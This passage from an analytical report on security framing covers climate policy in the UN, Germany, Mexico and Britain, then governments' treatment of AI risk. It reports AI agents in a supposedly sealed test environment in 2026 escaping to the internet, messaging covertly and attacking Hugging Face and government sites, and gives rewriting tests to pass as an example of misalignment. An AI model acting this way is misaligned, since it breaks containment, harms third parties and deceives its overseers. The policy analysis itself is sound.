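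Some of that record fits the national account well. Russia cast its veto while its army was gathering near Ukraine, and four days later it published demands that NATO pull back from eastern Europe. Nebenzia spent much of his speech on Western motives. The American speech of November 2025, which mentioned no large emitter except China, is close to a pure case. The successes fit too, since the Paris Agreement followed a 2014 joint announcement by Barack Obama and Xi Jinping.

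But resistance in the Council has not tracked great-power rivalry. China and Russia objected in 2007, when relations between the great powers were far better than they are now. In 2020 the United States was on the same side as both, despite its trade war with China and sanctions on Russia. The American position has instead depended on which party holds the White House, for reasons that have little to do with Russia or China. Sears can explain this through leaders' beliefs and domestic interests, as McDonald does through ideology. A theory with three such broad variables can explain most outcomes after the event, though, and rivalry, the distinctive part of Sears's theory, then explains less.

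Sears elsewhere counts three states as great powers because each could destroy humanity. All three now dislike climate resolutions in the Council, and their agreement on this produces no action. Agreement among great powers therefore helps only if they agree on the danger.

The draft that Russia vetoed was also hardly an attempt at macrosecuritization, since it mainly asked the Secretary-General for a report by the end of 2023. Sears could reply that the sponsors asked for so little because they expected vetoes, and Ireland did call the draft a modest first step. This is plausible, but Britain and France have not proposed binding emissions limits even in Council speeches, which cannot be vetoed.

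*Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (Uchaev and Kvartalnov, 2024) offers a different explanation, based on ideas about time. Calling something an existential threat to humanity implies that humanity's time could run out, and the paper links the failures over climate change and nuclear weapons to this implication. The people of Tuvalu have had to accept that their country's time may be limited, and they have been among the most persistent speakers on the subject. It is hard to tell from diplomats' speeches whether others resist the idea or just do not want to pay.

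### Was it the wrong body?

India's simpler explanation is that the attempt in the Council failed because climate change belongs under the climate convention. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, raise a related worry about Sears's proposals, questioning whether a security policy for humanity would protect people or extend the reach of the already powerful.

The Council is poorly equipped to cut emissions. It can impose sanctions but cannot build power grids, and sanctions on a large emitter would need the consent of that emitter or its allies. But concern about the forum does not explain every country's opposition. The United States and Russia also voted against the climate resolution in the General Assembly, where every country has a vote and resolutions are not binding, and the United States is leaving the climate convention itself. The explanation is more believable for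 India, which has negotiated under the convention for three decades and set targets there. However, India also helped weaken the wording on coal in Glasgow, so moving the issue to the convention would not have guaranteed much mitigation.

The Council has also acted on a threat other than war or weapons. In September 2014 it unanimously declared the Ebola epidemic in west Africa a threat to international peace and security, in a resolution sponsored by more than 130 countries. Neither explanation predicts this. The World Health Organization was the proper forum for a disease, and relations between Russia and the West were the worst since the Cold War, six months after Russia annexed Crimea.

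Responding to Ebola required less of the permanent members than responding to climate change would. They had to send money, doctors and some soldiers to three small countries for about a year, and none of them had an industry that depended on the virus. How much states had to give up also explains Sears's older cases fairly well. Richard Nixon renounced American biological weapons in 1969, partly because his advisers thought they had little military use, and the Biological Weapons Convention followed three years later. Nuclear weapons were far more useful, and in 1946 the United States would not give up its own until international controls were in place, while the Soviet Union would not stop trying to build one. Britain and France have the least fossil fuel production to lose of the five permanent members, and they are the two that still want climate change on the Council's agenda.

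## Why the same argument led to different policies in different countries

An American admiral who calls climate change a security issue may want a higher pier, while a German aid official who says the same may want money for wells in the Sahel. Several researchers have compared governments to find out whether the version of the security argument people use affects the policies that follow.

### Four countries

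In *The securitisation of climate change* (2016), Diez, von Lucke and Wellmann studied the United States, Germany, Mexico and Turkey from the 1990s to 2014. They classified security arguments by what the speaker said was threatened (a state or region, individual people, or the planet) and by whether the speaker described an urgent danger, like a war over water, or a diffuse risk, like a rising chance of crop failure across a continent. The project had set out this classification in *What's at Stake in Securitising Climate Change* (2013).

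| | What speakers said was threatened | Danger or risk | Who spoke | Policies the researchers link to the argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The state | Danger | Mostly defense think tanks | Defense planning; climate bills that failed |
| Germany | Individuals, mainly in poor countries | Mostly danger, with risk language from people who disliked alarm | Scientists, campaigners, aid groups, government advisers | Emissions targets, energy taxes, development aid |
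| Mexico | Individuals and the planet | Risk | Few influential speakers | Disaster response, insurance |
| Turkey | No version caught on | – | – | Almost none |

In *Overheated Security?*, von Lucke (2018) examined the first three cases in more depth and tried to explain the pattern using the philosopher Michel Foucault's distinction between several ways in which authorities exercise power. People who fear for the state want it to give orders and prepare its forces. Concern for individuals leads to projects that change how they live, such as new crops and training. Risk language suits insurers and planners, who deal in averages across a population.

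Like Trombetta, he judges the argument by the policies that followed, and counts those that people would not have accepted without it. He has to infer from documents and interviews which policies these were.

In the United States, he concludes, defense think tanks drew attention to climate change and reached conservatives who ignored environmentalists, while environmental groups and scientists lost influence over which solutions people discussed. The security argument came closest to producing mitigation policy in October 2009, when Senators John Kerry, a Democrat, and Lindsey Graham, a Republican, wrote together in the *New York Times* that climate change threatened the economy and national security. The House had already passed a bill to cap emissions, with eight Republican votes. Graham pulled out the following April and the Senate never voted, but the Pentagon's climate programs went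 ahead.

Mexico's case suggests that a country can pass major climate legislation without relying mainly on security arguments. In 2012 it passed one of the first comprehensive climate laws in a developing country, and von Lucke finds that politicians justified its climate policy mostly as an environmental duty, an economic opportunity and a matter of global justice. Security and risk arguments had more effect on civil protection and insurance. After 2018 a new president, Andrés Manuel López Obrador, built an oil refinery in the name of energy sovereignty, so the security argument that later most influenced Mexican energy policy was about fuel.

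Turkey was the last G20 member to ratify the Paris Agreement, in 2021, around the time the World Bank, France, Germany and others offered it about $3 billion in loans. The money probably influenced its decision more than fear of climate change did.

The study covers two countries with ambitious climate policies, Germany and Mexico, and two without, the United States and Turkey. Speakers in Germany and Mexico mostly worried about people, while speakers in the United States mostly worried about the state. This doesn't show that a focus on people produces mitigation, because the politics may have shaped the choice of argument. American think tanks spoke about national security because the environmental argument had already failed with Republicans, a problem German aid groups didn't have. The cases are also not independent, since German arguments influenced the debates in Mexico and Turkey.

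### Did security talk produce Germany's climate policy?

Germany is the best example for advocates of the security framing. Von Lucke credits the security argument with helping to justify an ecological tax reform, the move to renewable energy and some of the most ambitious emissions targets in the world. Most of the evidence is in Wellmann's 2016 working paper, *The successful securitisation of climate change in Germany*, which draws on over 90 parliamentary debates, more than 50 publications, events and speeches that used security language, and some 25 interviews.

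In 1986 a working group of the German Physical Society warned of a coming "climate catastrophe". That August the magazine *Der Spiegel* showed Cologne Cathedral half under water on its cover. The next year the governing Christian Democrats and Free Democrats applied for a parliamentary commission on protecting the atmosphere, with nine members of parliament and nine outside experts. By 1990 a working group of ministries was aiming to cut emissions by 25% by 2005. German conservatives had taken up the subject within a year of the physicists' warning, while American advocates spent decades trying to get conservatives in their own country to do the same.

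There are other explanations for this early success. The government had decided on a climate program in 1979, well before the warning. Wellmann also reports a suspicion that the physicists and the governing parties wanted to help nuclear power, which needed a new argument after the Chernobyl accident of April 1986. Voters were less persuaded. The West German Greens made climate a theme of their 1990 campaign, with the slogan "Everyone is talking about Germany. We're talking about the weather", and lost all their seats. Carbon dioxide emissions fell by about 18% by 2005, short of the 25% target, and much of that fall came from the collapse of East German industry.

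It is also doubtful that the cathedral cover was a security argument. It involved no enemy, no soldiers and no request for special powers. Wellmann counts it because her definition includes any claim that something valued is in existential danger. The German case is therefore evidence that alarm can work, but not much evidence for involving the military.

The dates cause more trouble for the later policies.

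| Period | Security talk in Germany | Mitigation policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1986–1990 | Strong | Commission of inquiry; 25% target |
| 1991–1997 | Weaker | Mostly stalled after reunification |
| 1998–2004 | Very little | Energy tax reform; renewable energy law |
| 2005–2009 | Strongest in 2007 | Target of a 40% cut by 2020 |

The two laws that did most to change energy use came in the quiet period, under a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens. Wellmann notes this and explains that campaigners had little reason to raise the alarm because the government was already acting. When the environment ministry presented a rare report on climate and conflict at the 2001 UN climate conference in Marrakesh, critics there accused it of moving attention from mitigation to adaptation.

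The tax reform, which began in 1999, does not look like a response to a climate emergency either. It raised taxes on motor fuel, heating fuel and electricity, used most of the revenue to lower pension contributions, and left out coal. Ministers presented it largely as a way to create jobs by making workers cheaper to employ. Sweden had introduced a carbon tax in 1991 as part of a reform that lowered income tax, so a government could adopt such a tax without the security argument.

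The 2007 talk of climate catastrophe came closer in time to Germany's 40% emissions target, but Schröder's coalition had already offered the same figure in 2002, on condition that the EU agreed to 30%. The publicity of 2007 may have helped turn that conditional offer into a plan. The nuclear phase-out is even harder to explain by concern about the climate, because Germany closed its last reactors in 2023 while planning to burn coal for up to 15 more years. Many Germans feared a reactor accident more than climate catastrophe.

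The security argument probably deserves some credit for the commission and the early target, but little for the tax or the renewable energy law. The alarm of the 1980s may have worked slowly, by shaping the people who wrote those laws ten years later, and the commission did train a generation of climate politicians. But other influences, including the anti-nuclear movement and the Greens' return to parliament, also had those ten years to take effect.

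German leaders still make the argument. Schultheiß and Künzel quote Chancellor Friedrich Merz saying in April 2026 that the climate crisis was intensifying conflicts around the world. A few months earlier he had pressed the EU to loosen its plan to end sales of new petrol and diesel cars in 2035.

### Threat language and risk language at the UN and in the EU

Morsut and Rhinard tested the difference between threat and risk on a much larger set of texts: 219 UN documents and 169 EU documents from 1972 to 2023. They searched for words beginning with "adapt", then for words and images associated with threat or risk. They read each matching paragraph, marked it as threat, risk or neither, and then labeled each document as a whole. They counted calls for immediate action against an existential danger as threat language, and talk of vulnerabilities that need monitoring and assessment as risk language.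 They also looked at who gained authority and what tools officials used, and interviewed 11 civil servants.

Risk language was far more common in both the UN and the EU. At the UN, interest in adaptation grew in the late 1980s, as experts came to believe that governments would not cut emissions enough. The UN published guidelines for assessing the effects of warming in 1994 and a handbook in 1998, and later introduced national adaptation programs for countries to fill in. The EU mostly ignored adaptation until about 2007, then adopted much of the UN's vocabulary and many of its methods, which appear in its 2013 and 2021 adaptation strategies.

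Threat language appeared mainly in the EU, often from its diplomats. It led to statements on climate diplomacy and, from 2018, to more concern about migration and supply chains outside Europe. It did not produce a distinct kind of adaptation policy, and the 2021 strategy returned to the language of risk.

The link between risk language and risk tools is partly built into the method, because Morsut and Rhinard treat the tools as one of the signs of a risk approach. Organizations that talk about assessing risk would also be expected to produce risk assessments. An engineer's manual on flood barriers could count as securitization under this scheme.

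Their claim that the UN prompted the EU's change is plausible, but their dating is imprecise. They say governments at the UN accepted the risk approach in 2007, first in the Security Council's April debate and then at a meeting of leaders in September. The European Commission published its first policy paper on adaptation in June of that year and must have been working on it well before April. UN and EU officials had also met at a European conference in late 2006, and the two bodies shared many experts, who may have been giving both the same advice.

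The documents all concern adaptation, so they cannot show whether either kind of language helped or hurt mitigation. But the history at the UN suggests that people there turned to adaptation because they had lost confidence in mitigation, and that the risk language came with that change. If so, the problem is different from the one critics usually worry about, and softer language would not have kept attention on emissions.

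### Britain in 2026

In Britain, the argument can now be followed from the beginning. In 2025 the Joint Intelligence Committee, which briefs ministers on threats, assessed how the collapse of ecosystems abroad would affect the country. According to UA.News' *Britain appoints special representative for climate security*, which relays a *Guardian* report, the committee warned of food shortages, mass migration and conflict between nuclear-armed states, and said Britain could feel the effects within five years.

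Keir Starmer's government held the assessment back for some months, then published a version through the environment department in January 2026 with little publicity. Smith (2026), in *Ecological security*, calls this a "backhanded way of publishing it" and notes a report that officials had removed parts. The published summary still began bluntly: "Global ecosystem degradation and collapse threaten UK national security and prosperity."

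Andy Burnham replaced Starmer in the summer and spent his first three weeks as prime minister dealing with the worst wildfires Britain had known. In September Miliband, now foreign secretary, told a New York audience that climate change belonged to "the generals, not just the green campaigners". He said governments should put climate and nature into their threat assessments, get better at managing shocks, and cut emissions to limit how bad things get. He called cutting emissions in some ways the most important of the three.

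By November the emphasis had moved. On the 12th, Miliband (2026) addressed ministers from Chad, Somalia, Yemen, Syria and South Sudan at the UN climate conference in Antalya (*Foreign Secretary speech on climate security at COP31*). He said he partly saw the security argument as "a way in which we can build an even wider coalition for climate action". But his plans were about money for fragile states, early warning, insurance and better coordination after disasters, and none of the three questions he put to the meeting concerned emissions. That is understandable, since Chad, for example, has hardly any emissions to cut.

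He said that countries in the most severe crises receive $2 of climate finance per person, compared with $162 in places that are not in crisis. The second figure is probably an average across countries, which counts a small island with one large project as much as India. It can't be a yearly average across people, because developing countries outside the fragile group have at least three billion inhabitants even without China, and $162 for each would come to nearly $500 billion, about four times what rich countries provided in 2022. Fragile states are getting too little, but the gap is smaller than 80 to 1.

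The same day, Burnham named Madeleine Alessandri, who had chaired the intelligence committee, as Britain's first special representative for climate security. The Straits Times' *Britain appoints ‘climate security’ envoy, a world first* (2026) quotes her describing the job as understanding climate threats, building resilience and being better prepared. ABC News' *UK names a climate security envoy* (2026) reports that Britain will put climate resilience high on the agenda when it chairs the G20 in 2027. These are adaptation tasks. The government has tied other measures to the campaign, but most of the mitigation measures among them predate it.

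| Measure | Purpose | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| 87% cut in emissions by 2040 | Mitigation | Official advisers recommended it in February 2025; the law required a decision by June 2026 |
| Clean power by 2030 | Mitigation | Labour's 2024 manifesto |
| Net zero by 2050 | Mitigation | Law since 2019 |
| £400 million for a tropical forest fund | Mitigation and nature | Britain had declined to pay into the fund in November 2025 |
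| £5 billion of private money for clean energy abroad | Mitigation | An aim announced for the Antalya conference |
| £331 million for vulnerable communities and "climate-driven instability" | Probably mostly adaptation | Announced around Miliband's UN meeting in September 2026 |
| Special representative | Adaptation | New in November 2026 |

The forest money is the most interesting item. The fund invests governments' contributions and uses the returns to pay countries for keeping their forests standing, so Britain should eventually get its money back. Britain's contribution closely fits the intelligence assessment, which was about ecosystems overseas, and it reverses an earlier refusal. But the government had changed in the meantime, and a prime minister who wanted to show leadership on the climate might have contributed anyway. If the Treasury's reasons become public and rely on the assessment,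 that would be good evidence for the advocates' case.

Persuading people who opposed climate policy would be better evidence that the argument works. In October 2025 the Conservatives promised to repeal the Climate Change Act, the 2008 law behind the 2040 target, and Reform UK wants to abandon net zero. Miliband's wider coalition would have to include some of these parties' politicians or voters for British climate policy to outlast a change of government. If either party decides to keep the targets before the next election, due by August 2029, and gives security as a reason, the campaign will have achieved something few others have. A former Conservative defense minister making the security argument in retirement would be much weaker evidence.

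It would also count if the security argument changed a costly decision. Burnham recently went the other way and authorized drilling in a North Sea gas field, which Greenpeace criticized. A British gas field is easy to defend on national security grounds while the Strait of Hormuz is still unreliable. If ministers cited national security to refuse the next one, that would show they meant warming when they used the phrase.

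Supporters of the security argument would have evidence that it works outside Britain if a government with weak climate policy tightened its target and gave security as part of the reason. There is little sign of this so far. Climate Action Tracker, a research group that ABC News cites, projects 2.6°C of warming if countries keep all their promises, the same as it projected in 2024 and 2025. Burnham was the only G7 leader at the conference. More envoys in other capitals, or more money for early warning systems, which would save lives, would be evidence that the idea is popular with foreign ministries, but not that it reduces emissions. The money for fragile states might also come out of clean energy projects elsewhere, and Starmer's aid cut leaves little room to avoid that.

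### When security arguments have gone with mitigation

Security arguments led to mitigation most readily where someone had already prepared the policy. The EU had Fit for 55 in draft when Russia invaded Ukraine, and in the late 1980s Germany had capable climate researchers and a new environment ministry. Where nothing was ready, attention went to the institutions that could act at once, which were often military.

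It also mattered who was in charge of the response. An energy or environment ministry that becomes alarmed can limit emissions, whereas diplomats and defense officials tend to issue statements, appoint envoys and plan for coping with the effects. Britain's new representative comes from intelligence and will need to persuade departments over which she has no authority.

For the security argument to lead to emissions cuts, the remedy for the danger had to be the same as the remedy for warming. This was true of dependence on Russian gas in a country with little coal, which could use wind and solar power instead. Governments can deal with flooded bases or arriving migrants in their own territory while emissions continue. The argument that climate change threatens people everywhere comes closer to meeting the condition, because no sea wall protects everybody, but officials can respond by protecting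 people a little better, as Mexico did with disaster insurance.

Finally, some powerful group stood to gain from the cuts or at least did not mind them. West German conservatives could cite concern about carbon dioxide to defend nuclear power. European industry wanted a replacement for Russian gas. In the United States, the senators the generals most needed to persuade came from coal- and oil-producing states.

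All of these conditions favor mitigation even if nobody mentions security, so it is hard to say how much the security argument added. In Europe after 2022 it sped up mitigation, which can be measured in new solar panels. In Germany it may have helped mitigation start earlier. Stronger evidence would be a country with weak climate politics and plenty of fossil fuel that cut its emissions after its generals made the security argument. The United States came closest to such a test between 2007 and 2010, with retired officers making the case, a sympathetic president and, for six months, a Republican senator helping to write a climate bill.

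## How governments have taken up AI catastrophe as a security matter

Climate advocates had to persuade defense ministries that warming was their responsibility, but AI needed no such campaign. The US Congress created a National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, four years before ChatGPT. But most of what governments have since done in the name of AI security deals with criminals and rival states, and only a little deals with AI systems that escape human control.

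### Dangers that share a name

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. For example, a system told to make software pass its tests might rewrite the tests.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their wishes. Misalignment can lead to it, but if operators can still switch off a misaligned system, they have not lost control of it.

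Misuse is a different problem, because the system does what its user wants, but the user wants something terrible, such as a nerve agent. Another worry is that AI will give a rival state's army, specifically China's, an advantage. This could happen even if no system malfunctions and no criminal misuses one.

Officials use "AI security" to mean protection against all of these. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) uses the term in yet another sense, to mean the "confidentiality, integrity, and availability of AI systems". This definition covers protecting AI systems from theft and sabotage, but not protecting people from AI.

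The remedies for these dangers overlap less than their shared name suggests. Keeping chips out of China does nothing about a misaligned American model, and a filter that blocks explanations of nerve agents won't stop a model that acts without being asked. The table sorts the main measures by the danger their texts or sponsors describe.

| Measure | Danger it mainly addresses | Does it bind AI developers? |
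|---|---|---|
| US controls on chip exports, since 2022 | Rival states | Only as buyers of chips |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Misuse and loss of control, outside military use | Yes |
| Call for a "Manhattan Project-like program", 2024 | Rival states | No, a recommendation to Congress |
| Britain's AI Security Institute, 2025 | Misuse, with some work on loss of control | No |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, 2025 | Misuse and rival states | No |
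| US executive order on pre-release testing, June 2026 | Misuse in cyber-attacks | No |
| US memorandum on military and intelligence AI, June 2026 | Rival states, and control of the government's own systems | Only government suppliers |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Left general | No |
| US–China dialogue, since September 2026 | Accidents, loss of control and military use | No |
| Super Intelligence Force, October 2026 | Mostly misuse | No |

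### The institutes in London and Washington

Britain founded the first government AI safety institute in November 2023. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that it would be renamed the AI Security Institute. In *Letter AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) told a parliamentary committee chair that the new name better reflected its focus on serious risks "with security implications". His examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, all of which involve people using AI to do harm. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, also announced a new criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office.

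Kyle did not drop loss of control altogether. The ministerial statement of 24 February, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), cites an international scientific report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and warns that risks may also come "from the models themselves". The government was much blunter about bias and freedom of speech, promising that the institute "will not focus on" either (GovInsider, *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*).

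The AI Security Institute's later work supports the milder reading of the change. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for research on keeping AI systems to their intended goals. The institute has since moved to the Cabinet Office and now describes its mission as a scientific understanding of "the risks posed by advanced AI", a phrase that could include any of the dangers above. Its work with the defense ministry's science laboratory worried some critics more than the name did. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) took that work as a sign that Britain was turning to military uses of AI systems that are easy to hack.

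The American institute changed more. On 3 June 2025 the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), Lutnick wanted it to study "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and foreign influence spread through adversaries' AI systems. CAISI also became industry's main point of contact in the government for testing, according to its parent agency, NIST (2025). One of its first large published evaluations, in autumn 2025, covered models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

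CIO Dive reports that Lutnick gave the center security tasks while complaining that officials had imposed censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", so he was objecting to the use of security as a reason to restrain American companies. The word "demonstrable" probably mattered most for loss of control. In June 2025 a sceptic could say that nobody had demonstrated loss of control outside a laboratory, and the center could leave it alone, but a year later that claim was harder to make.

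### Racing China

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" advanced AI, as quoted in War on the Rocks, an American publication on defense. The only danger this recommendation addresses is that China might acquire such AI first. Anyone who fears losing control of AI would see the program as part of the problem, because it would speed up the construction of the systems they worry about.

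Congress has not created such a program, but the idea caught on. In February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) reports that the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 described America as "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence" and listed 103 recommendations for winning it.

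Chip export controls are older and have legal force. The Biden administration began restricting sales of the most advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, citing their use in weapons and surveillance. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that under the latest rule, dated 16 November 2026, exporters need licenses to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where Chinese firms could otherwise use them through local data centers. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt.

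The exemption makes sense if the danger is China, but not if the danger is the AI itself, since a model trained by an American company in Malaysia could be as badly misaligned as any other. Donald Trump also suggested that week that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, could sell its Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced, though they could still help to train a dangerous model. The controls protect America's lead over China, and the administration treats even that as negotiable. Trump had put off tougher limits, and told reporters that he didn't want to insult China just before visiting it.

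### The European exemption

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, is the only measure in the table that requires AI developers to deal with loss of control. Companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The Act's introductory text lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among these risks. A code of practice that EU officials and experts completed in 2025 lists loss of control as one of four risks to examine, alongside weapons, cyber-attacks and harmful manipulation. The Commission's power to fine companies was due to begin in August 2026.

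However, the Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. Its drafters reasoned that the EU treaties leave national security to member states and that international law is better suited to regulating warfare. A company that sells the same system to hospitals and armies must still comply, but a version built only for an army is exempt. The exemption resembles the one the Pentagon sought at Kyoto but goes further, because Kyoto still required governments to report the emissions they did not have to count.

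It also means that the strongest legal treatment of loss of control is in a law about product safety and fundamental rights. That law does not apply where European governments treat AI as a matter of national security.

### Testing models before release

In 2023 Joe Biden signed an executive order that required companies to tell the government about their most powerful models and share the results of safety tests. Its definition of a dangerous model listed three abilities: helping people make weapons of mass destruction, carrying out powerful cyber-attacks, and evading human control through deception. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

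He returned to the subject on 2 June 2026 with the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under it, the director of the National Security Agency, which conducts electronic espionage, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The agencies base the threshold on classified tests of cyber ability. Developers can choose to give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order does not authorize any mandatory license or permit.

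The order is weaker than officials had planned. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft asked for 90 days. According to Newsday (2026), Trump had postponed a signing ceremony less than two weeks earlier because he feared a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead.

Of the three abilities in Biden's definition, only the one about cyber-attacks remains. Testing for it gives some protection against loss of control, since a model that is good at breaking into computers is more dangerous if it ever acts on its own. But the test measures what a model *can* do for an attacker, and the order does not mention whether the model would do the same thing unasked. Outsiders also cannot check how well the arrangement works. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), dated 9 September,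 advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the framework, which was still confidential.

The memorandum NSPM-11, on AI in the armed forces and intelligence agencies, followed three days after the order. Its definitions are surprisingly close to the vocabulary of people who worry about misalignment. It defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed", and "steerability" as the ability to shape a system's internal behavior so that it pursues given objectives. The memorandum directs agencies to prioritize research on both and to adopt only systems that have both.

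These requirements cover only what the government itself uses, and the memorandum is at least as concerned with control by the wrong people. Agencies must make sure that "no commercial entity or adversary" can disable an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. This rule, which covers suppliers as well as enemies, followed a dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to War on the Rocks, the company lost a Defense Department contract because it objected to uses connected with autonomous weapons and surveillance, the department then labeled it a "supply chain risk", and courts found this unlawful.

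Militaries have good reason not to want a company to be able to switch off their equipment in a war. But the clause makes loss of control harder to handle, because it prevents the developer, which may be the first to notice that a model is misbehaving, from acting alone.

Commentators disagreed about whether the two directives made AI policy more cautious. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, a magazine article for the Arms Control Association, described a "more cautious, custodial stance". *Speed Over Caution* (2026), in Small Wars Journal, described a shift from governance first to speed first. Klare's description fits the order, which created some review where there had been little. The Small Wars Journal article was about the memorandum, whose first policy goal is to accelerate adoption. The memorandum also rescinded a 2024 Biden memorandum that had asked the American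 safety institute to test whether models could carry out malicious acts autonomously.

### After the agents' break-ins

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, in a supposedly sealed environment. War on the Rocks reports that the agents set up an unsanctioned message board, exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, got onto the internet, and attacked the company Hugging Face to get information for their task. *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*, in the Brazilian magazine Veja, reports that OpenAI's agents also entered an Australian government portal and several American government websites, and that similar behavior was later reported at other companies.

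These were cases of misalignment by the definition above, because nobody had told the agents to attack anyone. They were at most a brief and partial loss of control, since OpenAI could still shut the agents down. They also fit badly into the law that the June order relies on, because the order directs prosecutors to go after anyone who "utilizes AI" to break into a computer, which implies that a person intended the break-in.

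Some official language changed afterwards. "Incident" had mostly meant an attack on an AI system or a malfunction of one, as in NSPM-11, but AI incidents now became a subject for diplomacy. At their September summit, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents, and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that a new bilateral dialogue would meet by November. The Trump administration calls AI in general "super intelligence", or SI, and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports the White House's claim that both leaders agreed to use the term.

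American officials also began to talk about human control. On 10 November the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). His statement goes further than the June order, which provides for testing only cyber ability. It is also the clearest suggestion in an official American speech that the danger could come from the technology itself.

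The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new chip rule took effect. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Bessent saying they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Biden and Xi had made a narrower commitment about nuclear weapons in 2024. Xi's own statement called more broadly for AI to remain under human control. The agreement on military decisions is welcome, but it would not have covered the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they worked for a company and no commander was involved.

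Trump told the other leaders in Shenzhen that AI was almost entirely good but had some bad sides that called for great care. In the same speech he rejected any "globalist" regulation that would control or stifle it. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) contrasts this with Xi's position. The two do differ, but Xi asked only for communication and coordination, and promised no limits on Chinese developers.

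The incidents changed speeches much more than they changed the tasks of American agencies. On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. It will consult consumers, religious organizations, infrastructure operators and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn't leave workers behind* says the force will draw up "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats". That phrase most naturally refers to threats from people using AI, though Clayton could read it more broadly.

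A month later, the Justice Department created its own task force, whose focus was clearer. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) lists the task force's targets as foreign states, international criminal organizations, and people or companies engaged in fraud. The list does not include AI agents acting on their own initiative, although such agents had attacked a company four months earlier.

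On 29 September the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. The accord has no legal force. An auditor could help prevent loss of control by examining how well a company contains its agents, but that depends on what the company asks the auditor to examine.

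Six days earlier, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had briefed the UN Security Council, and the Associated Press summarized their message as a warning that AI could be a risk to everyone. Britain had called the Council's first debate on AI in 2023, as it had called the first on climate change. Altman and Amodei were warning of a danger to humanity from technology their own companies were building, whereas no oil company chief ever gave a comparable warning about climate change.

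### What researchers found in the texts

The fullest study of this language is Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells's *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They marked passages in 25 American texts from government bodies, scientific and technical groups, and the media, using 30 codes such as "risk", "adversary" and "militarization". They then counted the codes and looked at which appeared together. Like Morsut and Rhinard, they distinguished threat language from risk language.

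Government texts differed by institution:

| Share of all coded passages | Biden's executive order, 2023 | National Security Commission on AI, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Militarization | 1.60% | 10.67% |
| Regulation | 20.32% | 3.34% |

The Commission's text also referred to China 696 times. Scientists and technical groups mostly wrote that humanity was in danger, including in the one-sentence statement of 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, was among the exceptions. His widely read 2024 essay named the "free world" as what needed protecting and China as the threat.

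The code "militarization" appeared together with "adversary" 18 times and never with "catastrophic", while "control" appeared with "catastrophic" 41 times. The people who wrote about armies and those who wrote about catastrophe seem to have been in separate discussions.

The study has the same weakness as Vogler's comparison of defense papers with climate pledges, because a document's purpose affects how much it discusses security. Congress set up the Commission to advise on national security, so it would be expected to write about armed forces. A Congressional Research Service report with an even higher share for militarization, 43.7%, is titled *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*. The researchers also do not report whether a second person would have coded the passages the same way. They suggest that party may matter, since most of the threat language came from Trump's first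 term and most of the risk language from Biden's, but they rightly call this inconclusive.

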